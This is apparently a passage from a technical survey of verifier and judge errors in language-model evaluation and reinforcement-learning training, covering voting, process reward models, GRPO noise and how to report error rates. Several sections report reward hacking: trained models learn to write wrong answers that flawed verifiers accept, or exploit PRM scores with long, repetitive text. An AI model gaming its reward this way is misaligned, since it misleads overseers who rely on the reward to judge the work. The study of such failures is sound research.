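But the ceiling can rise even when the false positive rate does. If a judge instead accepts each correct answer 60 percent of the time, voting raises the true positive rate from 60 to 100 percent, and the ceiling rises from 46 to 53 percent.

Real judges showed both effects. Iyengar compared one vote with a majority of nine, drawn at random from eight judges:

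| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Change in acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Average ceiling with one vote (%) | 71.8 | 56.9 |
| Average ceiling with nine votes (%) | 71.7 | 63.8 |
| Change in success with 64 samples | About none | +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, nine votes lowered the ceiling for 61 percent of the problems but hardly changed the average, so the extra votes were more wasteful than harmful. For a third of the wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges accepted the answer, so a majority vote would accept it too.

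Extra votes use as much of the budget as extra samples in these tests, so a fixed rule for dividing the budget can waste much of it. Drawing as many samples as possible and asking one judge was nearly optimal on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA. Asking nine times was never the best choice. Iyengar's method estimates the error rates from a small labelled sample and then chooses the split. On held-out problems, it came within 0.1 points of the best possible split on both benchmarks.

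Using judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, they carry as much information as this many independent judges:

Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member 71.8 percent. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

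Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9 percent of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds the same problem in ten open-weight judges, estimating that they provide only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agree. Neither study is about checking mathematics, and human annotators disagreed on many of Kohli's items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But Iyengar's MATH-500 results show that judges also share mistakes on problems with clear answers.

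### Guiding a solution step by step

A process reward model (PRM) can also guide a solution while the generator is still writing it. At each step, the system considers several continuations and favours those that the PRM scores highly. Errors can do more damage here than in best-of-N, because wrongly rejecting a correct first step loses every solution that begins with it, rather than just one complete solution.

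Small errors can also accumulate. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an artificial task. A generator writes a string of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, all equally likely, and a string is valid if it has no *c*. The verifier always recognises *c*, but it scores strings ending in *a* 10 percent too high. The system therefore picks *a* 52.4 percent of the time at each step, instead of 50 percent.

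In a string of 100 letters, that means about two extra a's, which is hard to notice because the number varies by about five by chance. In a string of 10,000 letters, it means about 240 extra, while chance variation is only about 50, so the results hardly overlap with what an exact verifier would produce. In general, the distortion grows with the square root of the length until it is nearly complete. All the strings are still valid, so in this example the error distorts the mix of solutions but doesn't make any of them incorrect.

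A verifier whose scores lag one step behind can be useless as a guide. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the system writes a string of 0s and 1s in which about 73 percent of the digits should be 1s. If the verifier's score reflects only the digits before the newest one, both candidates for the next digit get the same score. The system then writes 50 percent 1s, as it would without a verifier. The same delay would do no harm if the verifier only had to reject flawed solutions once they were complete. This is a practical reason to test whether a verifier finds the exact step where an error occurs, as ProcessBench does.

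A late score does show whether the previous step was good, which is useful if the system can go back. Rohatgi and colleagues propose a method that sometimes deletes the latest step. The system moves to a new step with a probability proportional to its score, and the chance of deleting that step later is proportional to the same score. If the verifier overrates a step, the system is more likely to take it but also more likely to delete it, and the two effects cancel out. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this prevents errors from accumulating if the verifier's scores are always within a constant factor of the true values and the system can check the final result exactly. The method needs more computation, which grows with at least the square of the solution's length.

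The experiments so far are small. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a simple Python function, backtracking gave a more accurate mix of lengths than guidance without it, but did not clearly improve the mix of data types. The other tasks were artificial, such as completing strings of balanced brackets, so it is still unknown whether the method helps with mathematical reasoning. Errors may well accumulate in mathematical reasoning too, which would help explain why two of Gan and colleagues' PRMs differed much more on beam search than on best-of-N.

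## What does each kind of error cost when a verifier supplies the reward in training?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to each problem. The verifier gives each solution a reward, usually 1 if it accepts the solution and 0 if it rejects it, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely.

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each solution only with the others for the same problem. It calculates a solution's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the solution's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes solutions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose a model writes eight solutions, and the verifier correctly gives two of them a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The average reward is 0.25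 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct solutions have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### Why random errors weaken the signal

Suppose the verifier makes its mistakes at random. Correct solutions then get an average reward equal to the true positive rate (TPR), and incorrect ones an average equal to the false positive rate (FPR). The difference is TPR − FPR, or J, and subtracting the group average from both leaves it unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation, σ, gives the average gap in advantage between correct and incorrect solutions:

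Gap = J / σ

σ = √(q × (1 − q)), where q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Here p is the share of solutions that are correct and q is the share that the verifier accepts. The formula is exact only for large groups. With p at 0.25, the gap is 2.31 for a perfect verifier and 1.71 for verifier A scored against final answers (TPR 0.88, FPR 0.10), so A's mistakes weaken the signal by about a quarter. Some versions of the method skip the division by σ, which makes the gap equal to J.

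*Rate or Fate?* derives from this formula that correct solutions become more common if J is above zero, and incorrect solutions come to dominate if J is below zero. If J is zero, training has no consistent direction. To test this, the researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped some of the unit tests' verdicts. They trained it five times in each setting, for 1,410 steps. The model initially solved 12.8 percent of the validation problems on the first attempt. The false negative rate (FNR) in the results is 1 − TPR.

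| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The results follow the predicted order, and the model lost nearly all of its ability when trained with a verifier only slightly worse than a coin flip. A limit on solution length may have contributed to that loss. The software gave a reward of 0 to any solution over the limit, so if the failing model wrote longer solutions, J would have fallen further.

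The two settings with a J of 0.3 reached different final accuracies, 16.0 percent with only false negatives and 14.6 percent with only false positives. The formula can explain this, because σ depends on the type of error even when J doesn't. At the starting accuracy of 12.8 percent, the gap is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. In real groups of eight, the two values are closer, about 0.75 and 0.60, because a verifier that makes only false negatives often rejects all eight solutions, and the model then learns nothing from the group.

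By the same formula, the order reverses once the model solves more than half of its attempts. At 90 percent accuracy, the gap would be 0.68 with only false negatives and 1.76 with only false positives. The model in the experiment never got near that stage, so the experiment shows only that random false positives do more harm when a weak model trains on hard problems.

### Does random noise only slow learning?

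In the theory behind *Rate or Fate?*, the model eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect verifier whenever J is above zero, so noise only slows learning. The experiment can't confirm this because it stopped while the noisy runs were still behind. Most training has a fixed budget, in which case slower learning means lower final accuracy.

More time may not be enough if training includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its original version. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with this penalty, random errors lower the accuracy that training eventually reaches, though the loss can be negligible if the penalty is weak. Suppose the model initially solves a problem 30 percent of the time, and the verifier has an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2. Their formula gives a final success rate of 64 percent if the penalty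 has a weight of 1, but over 99.9 percent if the weight is 0.1. With a perfect verifier, the rate is close to 100 percent in both cases.

The losses in their experiments were often much larger than that. They flipped rewards at random and measured final accuracy, in percent:

| Model and test | No noise | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 50.2 |
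| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | 24.9 |

At a J of 0.3, one model lost 27 points and another lost almost nothing, so J alone is a poor guide to the size of the loss. The loss also depends on the training setup. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs had a fixed length and no clipping, a common limit on how much one update can change the model. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy results by about 6 points.

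El Mansouri and colleagues also tried to correct for the noise by subtracting the FPR from each reward and dividing by J. In the version used for the table, this amounts to multiplying the learning signal by 1/J. For Qwen3-4B at a J of 0.3, the stronger signal raised accuracy from 24.9 to 31.6 percent, recovering only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to noise.

Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), a model trained on programming problems ended within 1 point of the noise-free result at noise rates up to 20 percent, and within about 2 points at 30 percent, though the confidence intervals allow larger losses. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 with 40 percent of rewards flipped and 75.9 percent without noise. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with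 30 percent of rewards flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that noise level, where J is 0.4.

A reward can seem to help when J is zero. Gupta and Joshi report that completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on a newer test. One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. As evidence, it could complete 54.6 percent of them from the first 60 percent of their text. Another explanation is that clipping strengthens behaviors the model already has. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but an improvement on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a verifier works.

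### Random and systematic errors

The J result assumes that a verifier has one error rate for all correct solutions and one for all incorrect solutions. Real verifiers make systematic errors, which depend on what a solution contains. For example, a rule-based checker might reject every answer that writes fractions a certain way. A model can learn to produce or avoid whatever triggers these errors, so the error rates change during training.

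In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how verifier errors affect training by adding known errors to a perfect verifier for arithmetic problems. Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, the language a Qwen model used for nearly all its answers at first. The model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A model can't adapt like this if the verifier rejects every solution to some kind of problem, because it gets no reward to learn from on those problems.

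Systematic false positives did more damage. In some runs, the model learned to produce the kind of wrong answer that the verifier accepted, and the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. Almost every solution then got the same reward, so the advantages shrank to zero and accuracy stopped rising. In other runs, accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report that one of these ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a perfect verifier.

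These collapses contradict the simple rule about J. The verifier accepted every correct answer, so its TPR was 1 and its J could not be negative, yet the model got worse. The rule fails because the verifier reliably rewarded one kind of solution that was usually wrong. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the untrained model wrote such solutions and whether they tended to be better or worse than its other solutions.

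A verifier's low error rate before training can therefore understate the harm it does. One verifier in these experiments accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one. A second accepted those answers only if they fell on one side of the right one, so it made fewer mistakes at the start. Training with the second verifier still gave a worse result, probably because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

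Using a perfect verifier on some steps can help. Using it on one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required it on one step in two. The task was simple and the errors were artificial, so these results show that such outcomes are possible, but not how common they are.

Wrong answer keys also cause systematic errors. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) object that random flips imitate rule-based verifiers poorly, because those verifiers treat the same answer the same way every time. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers, which lowered scores by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar test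 in which up to 30 percent wrong labels made little difference in most settings. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science when 70 percent of the labels were wrong, but their results on graph problems were worse at 50 percent.

### More accurate verifiers can give worse training

Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with several verifiers as rewards, and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks. The best result was 55.0 percent with a rule-based checker alone, and 57.3 percent when a small language model rechecked the answers that the rules had rejected. More training didn't close the gap, so the rules' false negatives did more than slow learning. In general science, where the rules recognised only 47 percent of correct answers, rechecking added 3.6 points.

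They then fine-tuned the small model to check answers better. On a fixed test of answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its TPR from 0.49 to 0.62. But using it as the reward in training gave worse results than using the original, with a best result of 55.6 percent. After about 450 training iterations, the rewards it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o's judgments of the same kind of output did not, and accuracy then collapsed. The model being trained had learned to write wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and such answers were too rare in the fixed test to affect the verifier's score.

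Another verifier, which gave verdicts without writing out any reasoning, agreed closely with GPT-4o throughout training. The original small model didn't cause a collapse either, but it showed weaknesses in separate tests. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training wasn't strong enough to find them, so the same verifier might fail when used to train a stronger model.

El Mansouri and colleagues' results include a similar mismatch between J and accuracy after training. In their tests, AceMath-7B-RM, the strict reward model described earlier, had a J of 0.59, while another reward model, with an FPR of 0.22 and an FNR of 0.32, had a J of 0.46. But without the noise correction, Llama-3.2-1B reached 52.5 percent on GSM8K when trained with AceMath and 64.0 percent with the other reward model. A Qwen model also did worse with AceMath, by 1.7 points. The tests used planted mistakes, so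 AceMath's J may have been lower during training.

Static accuracy still has some value. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it.

### When leaky tests did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied false positives that occur naturally in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. The original tests, about three per task, accepted some wrong programs. Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters either on these tests or on a separate set of about 105 tests per task, keeping everything else the same. Each version had five runs of 400 steps. Before training, Zhang publicly committed to an analysis plan that counted a loss of less than 1.5 points as acceptable.

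Rewards from the original tests were 8.4 points higher on average than rewards from the larger set. But on new tasks, the copy trained with the original tests scored only 0.2 points below the copy trained with the larger set, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points on the difference. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger set and judged 48 percent of them to be wrong. Many of the others were acceptable programs that a faulty extra test had rejected.

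These false positives rose only slightly, from 14.5 percent of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training to 15.2 percent in the last, unlike those in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, which became much more common. Untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, and the model didn't learn to repeat one wrong program. On the task with the most false positives, all 55 were different. The errors were also specific to particular tasks, so making one taught the model little that would earn rewards on others.

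Sampling 16 programs per task before training helped Zhang predict where the original tests would reward incorrect programs. Zhang measured what share of the sampled programs that passed the original tests failed the larger set. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among rewarded programs during training. A team could use the same check to decide which tests to improve first.

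The result is only partly reassuring because both copies improved by just 2 to 3 points on new MBPP tasks. There was little progress for false positives to undo, and a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the average gain. Two other small models gave similar results, and the share of false positives hadn't grown after 800 steps. Results could differ with larger models or longer training.

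### Rewarding the steps

Even a perfect answer checker accepts flawed solutions with right answers, so its J, measured against whether the reasoning is sound, would be 0.97 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench and only 0.66 on the Omni-MATH part. Rewarding right answers therefore favours sound reasoning on average, though less strongly on hard problems. But it can't teach a model to prefer a sound solution over a flawed one with the same right answer, since both get a reward of 1.

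A process reward model (PRM) can tell some of these solutions apart, but using one as the only reward has gone badly. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1 to 31.2 percent. In another, 43 percent of the gain in reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased the solutions, so much of the gain had come from wording. The collapse didn't occur when researchers used the PRM only for problems where every solution had failed, since the model learns nothing from an answer checker on those problems.

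*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of combining a PRM with an answer checker. The first adds the average step score to the reward for the final answer. The second, called PROF, uses the PRM only to choose which solutions to train on, so the reward still depends only on the final answer. Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to a problem, ten of them with right answers, and training will use eight. PROF keeps the four right-answer solutions with the highest average step scores and four of the six with wrong answers.

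Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent, was:

| Model | Answers only | Step scores added | PROF, wrong answers chosen at random | PROF, wrong answers with low step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

Adding step scores to the reward made all three models worse than training on answers alone. Ye and colleagues found that the solutions became long and repetitive, which they take as a sign that the model had learned to exploit the PRM's scores. PROF mostly avoids this because a high step score alone doesn't earn a reward. It also worked with a much weaker PRM, with which the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 51.0 percent using the first version and 50.5 percent using the second. PROF generates extra solutions, but it still outperformed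 answer-only training when both used the same amount of computation.

The evidence for better reasoning is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a flaw in 8 percent of right-answer solutions after answer-only training and in 6 percent after PROF. Before training, a Claude model found flaws in 26 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's right-answer solutions, so most of the improvement seems to come from rewarding answers, if the two checks are comparable. PROF's filter is also fairly crude. Discarding the half of the right-answer solutions with the lowest step scores removed 66 percent of the flawed ones, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected from discarding half at random.

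## How should false positives and false negatives be counted and reported?

Comparing two verifiers usually means weighing one kind of error against the other, and that requires a price for each. If p is the share of items that are correct and FNR is 1 − TPR, the expected cost per item is:

Cost = p × FNR × c_FN + (1 − p) × FPR × c_FP

Here c_FN is the harm from one false negative and c_FP the harm from one false positive. When both are 1, the formula gives the ordinary error rate, so ranking verifiers by accuracy means treating the two errors as equally harmful. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that this is rarely justified. In their automated review of papers from three 2024 conferences, accuracy was still the most common metric at two.

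The two reward models that El Mansouri and colleagues tested on GSM8K with planted mistakes swap places as the costs change. AceMath-7B-RM has an FPR of 2.0 percent and an FNR of 39.2 percent. The other, Llama3.1-8B-ORM, has 21.6 and 32.4 percent. If half of the solutions are correct, the costs per item are:

| Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative | AceMath | Llama ORM |
|---|---|---|---|
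| 4 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

AceMath makes 19.6 points fewer false positives than the Llama ORM and 6.8 points more false negatives, so the two perform equally well if a false negative is 19.6/6.8, or 2.9, times as harmful as a false positive. This ratio depends on the share of solutions that are correct. If 90 percent were correct, the Llama ORM would be better unless a false positive were at least 3.1 times as harmful as a false negative.

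The formula adds up errors one at a time, which suits a filter that judges each solution separately. In best-of-N, a false negative has no fixed weight, because the harm it does depends on whether another correct sample can replace the rejected one.

### A threshold from the costs

Suppose a verifier's scores are calibrated, so a solution with score s is correct with probability s. Accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − s) × c_FP, and rejecting it has an expected cost of s × c_FN. Accepting is at least as cheap when:

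s ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a false positive is four times as harmful as a false negative, the verifier should accept only when the estimated probability of correctness is 0.8 or above. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5.

Calibrated scores also let users adjust the threshold when the share of correct solutions changes, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out. Suppose the scores are calibrated on a set where half of the solutions are correct, but only a tenth are correct in use. The odds that any solution is correct are then nine times lower. A score of 0.8 used to mean odds of 4 to 1, and now it means 4 to 9, or a 31 percent chance. To be 80 percent sure, the user needs a score of 0.97, which originally meant odds of 36 to 1. This works only if correct and incorrect solutions each get the same spread of scores as before.

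Often nobody knows exactly how harmful each kind of error is. Flores and colleagues suggest averaging over a range of plausible values. The Brier score is, up to a constant factor, the expected loss averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1, including thresholds that no user would choose. Flores and colleagues derive a version that covers only part of that range. Someone who thinks a false positive is between one and nine times as bad as a false negative would average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. For two verifiers that only accept or reject, it is simpler to publish the ratio of false-positive harm to false-negative harm at which their ranking reverses, and let readers decide whether their own ratio is higher or lower.

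### Steps, solutions or problems

The same verifiers can rank differently depending on what counts as one item. Pandit and colleagues scored each verifier in Hard2Verify on individual steps, on whole solutions and on finding the first error. Three of the PRMs had these balanced accuracies, in percent:

| PRM | Steps | Whole solutions | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniversalPRM-7B | 64.2 | 54.7 | 26.1 |
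| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 57.6 | 63.1 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8 | 66.8 | 41.8 |

The verifiers' ranking on steps is the reverse of their ranking on the other two tests. Judging by its scores, UniversalPRM accepts about 80 percent of correct steps but only about 28 percent of entirely correct solutions, because one false alarm is enough for it to reject a solution.

Pooling all the steps also gives long solutions more weight. Suppose a verifier checks ten sound solutions, nine with 5 steps each and one with 55. If it wrongly flags 11 steps in the long solution and none in the others, it has flagged 11 percent of all steps, but an average of only 2 percent of the steps per solution. The first figure weights every step equally and the second weights every solution equally, so a paper should specify which it reports.

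Averaging over test sets of unequal size can distort results in the opposite direction, by giving too much weight to a few items. Zhang and colleagues' average for flawed solutions with right answers gives a quarter of the weight to seven GSM8K solutions. Skywork-PRM-7B scores slightly higher than EurusPRM-Stage2 on that average, with 27.8 percent against 27.4, because it found one more of the seven GSM8K errors. Overall, it found only 86 of the 521 errors (16.5 percent), while EurusPRM-Stage2 found 112 (21.5 percent).

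### Several solutions to one problem

Test sets often contain many solutions to each problem, and a verifier's errors on solutions to the same problem tend to be correlated. For example, a checker that can't read square roots may reject every correct solution to a problem whose answer contains one. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) studied 24,998 groups of eight solutions, each written by a small Qwen model for a single problem. Rule-based checkers' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within groups. The formula that Kohli used for panels of judges implies that eight solutions with this correlation carry as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, independent ones.

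With 1,000 problems and eight solutions to each, 8,000 verdicts provide only about as much information as 1,700 independent ones, because verdicts on the same problem are correlated. Error bars that ignore this are too narrow by a factor of about 2.2. The correlation varies with the form of the answer, from almost zero for answers with units written as text to 0.69 for those with square roots. Xin cautions that some of it may reflect how hard each problem is, but error bars have to allow for it whatever its cause.

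*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for data like these. This method adds a term to the usual variance for every pair of results from the same group. The term is positive if both results are above average or both are below it. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the usual one. The paper also recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of items.

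Collecting more solutions to the same problems reduces variance less than adding problems. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, a second solution to every problem reduces the variance by a third, while doubling the number of problems halves it. Extra solutions can never reduce the variance by more than two thirds, however many are collected.

When two verifiers judge the same solutions, researchers should calculate the difference between their results on each solution, then find the standard error of the mean difference. If the two sets of results vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mean difference is half what it would be with separate test sets of the same size.

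### Small samples

Four of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues tested have a detection rate of 42.9 percent on those seven GSM8K solutions, which looks precise but means that each found three errors out of seven. For a rate r measured on n items, the Wilson interval is:

(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95 percent confidence interval for three out of seven is 16 to 75 percent, which is so wide that it gives almost no evidence about whether these PRMs are good at the task.

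The more familiar formula, r ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n), can fail badly with so few items. Two other PRMs found none of the seven errors, and the formula gives them an interval from 0 to 0, as if the result were certain, while the Wilson interval is 0 to 35 percent. In simulations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) found that the familiar 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time, even with 100 items. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. For grouped data, they favour a Bayesian model because clustered standard errors also proved unreliable in small samples.

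The sample size for each error rate is the number of items in the class it is computed on, not the size of the test set. If a verifier accepted all four of Claude Sonnet 4's fully correct solutions in Hard2Verify, its TPR on that generator's solutions would be 100 percent, but the confidence interval would extend down to 51 percent.

These intervals account only for sampling error. Changing the generator can matter more. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested a judge based on Mistral Large on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. The judge's J was 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B (interval −0.06 to 0.25) and 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B (0.28 to 0.49).

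The difference matters when researchers use a judge's error rates to correct its verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate both rates from human-labelled answers, with intervals that allow for error in the labelled sample as well as in the test. The usual correction is:

Share correct = (share accepted − FPR) / J

If a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 accepts 58 percent of answers, the corrected share of right answers is (0.58 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 60 percent. But when Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both Gemma and Qwen in biology, the estimate put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen when it was actually 4.8 points ahead.

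### Verdicts that don't fit

Some verifiers return no verdict on some items. Xin compared rule-based checkers with human labels on 5,556 answers. A checker that compares numbers was 98.2 percent accurate on the 31 percent of answers it could judge, but its accuracy would be 30 percent if every missing verdict counted as an error. A checker that required an exact match judged all the answers and was 75.9 percent accurate, so neither checker was better on both accuracy and coverage.

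How missing verdicts are counted can change an error rate a lot. If a verifier accepts 70 of 100 correct solutions, rejects 10 and returns nothing for 20, its FNR is 12.5 percent if the missing verdicts are excluded and 30 percent if they count as rejections. The second figure describes a system that discards whatever the verifier doesn't accept. Researchers should therefore report the number of missing verdicts separately for correct and incorrect items, so that readers can apply their own rule.

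A verifier can also abstain on purpose, for example by passing a solution to a person. Abstaining is worthwhile when its expected loss is lower than that of either accepting or rejecting. If the loss is 4 for a false positive, 1 for a false negative and 0.5 for a human check, a calibrated verifier should reject a solution when its estimated probability of being correct is below 0.5, accept it above 0.875 and ask a person in between.

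Flagging the wrong step of a flawed solution does no harm if the verifier is only a filter, because the solution is still rejected, but it is a failure if somebody will repair the solution from that step. Three counts for flawed solutions (right step flagged, wrong step flagged, no error found) cover both uses. ProcessBench accuracies don't separate the last two, so readers can't use them to calculate how much harm a verifier's errors would do. On the OlympiadBench part, for example, QwQ-32B-Preview named the right step in 61.4 percent of flawed solutions, so its false positive rate (the share of flawed solutions it accepted) could be anywhere from 0 to 38.6 percent.

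Error rates are best calculated both with and without disputed labels, as Recchia and colleagues' datasets allow. Annotator agreement is useful, but high agreement doesn't guarantee good labels. In Xin's study, two annotators agreed on all 200 answers that both had labelled. Xin calls this atypical for a task with ambiguous cases and recommends repeating the check under stricter conditions.

### The October 2026 protocol

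Gupta and Joshi end their survey of verifier errors with a list of what studies of training should report. On the verifier itself, they ask for:

- its identity, version and settings, and the share of answers it can judge
- the FPR and FNR, or J with an interval, on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training
- whether the errors are random or systematic, with separate tests of false positives and false negatives
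- the results of deliberate attempts to fool a model-based verifier
- the share of invalid responses.

They also call for tracking a trusted reward alongside the training reward, reporting results for more than one model family, auditing answer keys, and releasing all verdicts and code.

Measuring a verifier's errors twice, on the model's own outputs, is probably the most valuable practice. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier looked better than the original on a fixed test, but its weakness appeared only after hundreds of training iterations. Publishing the verdicts is nearly as useful, because other researchers can then calculate whatever rates they need.

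Allowing J in place of the two error rates is a mistake, though an understandable one in a training protocol, where J has a role in the theory. Verifiers E and F from the earlier example both have a J of 0.6, but with many samples one reaches 85 percent accuracy and the other 54 percent. J alone is also not enough to calculate an expected cost. Fiedler's own checklist for language-model judges is stricter. It includes both error rates and J, all with intervals, and adds the difference in J when comparing models.

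Gupta and Joshi's list also omits the standard of correctness, the threshold and the label balance, all of which change the numbers. And a trusted reward may be unavailable in the settings where people rely on imperfect verifiers.

### A minimal report

A short table can hold most of what a reader needs. Here is one for verifier A from the running example, with invented details where the example had none:

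| Item | Verifier A |
|---|---|
| Standard of correctness | No wrong step, whatever the final answer |
| Unit | Whole solutions, one for each of 1,000 problems |
| Accepted: sound, right answer | 360 of 400 |
| Accepted: flawed, right answer | 80 of 100 |
| Accepted: flawed, wrong answer | 50 of 500 |
| Accepted: sound, wrong answer | None in the set |
| False positive rate | 21.7% (18.6 to 25.1) |
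| False negative rate | 10.0% (7.4 to 13.3) |
| Label balance | 40% sound |
| Threshold | 0.5, chosen on 300 other solutions |
| Generator | Model, version and sampling settings |
| Missing verdicts | None |
| Disputed labels | 25, with both rates recalculated without them |

The counts for the four categories matter most. A reader can use them to calculate the rates against final answers, precision at a different label balance, or the weighted total of errors for any weights given to false positives and false negatives.

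Labeling steps takes a lot of expert time. Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours of human work for 200 solutions, or about two and a half hours each. But a solution with a wrong answer is almost always flawed, so experts need to check only those with right answers, and a random sample of them may be enough. Verifier A accepts 440 solutions with right answers, of which 80 are flawed. If experts checked 100 of the 440 and found 18 flawed, the confidence interval for the true share would be 12 to 27 percent. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that the problem is not negligible. If experts also checked a similar sample of the right-answer solutions that A rejects, they could estimate both of its error rates with sound reasoning as the standard.

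A leaderboard needs a single number to rank verifiers, and Collot and colleagues make a good case for balanced accuracy when the aim is to choose a judge for comparing models. But ranking by any single number implies a cost ratio between false negatives and false positives. Balanced accuracy and J give the same order as expected cost if c_FN/c_FP equals (1 − p)/p. When only 10 percent of solutions are correct (p = 0.1), this ratio weights a false negative nine times as heavily as a false positive. Printing the two error rates beside the headline number takes little space and lets readers apply a different ratio.
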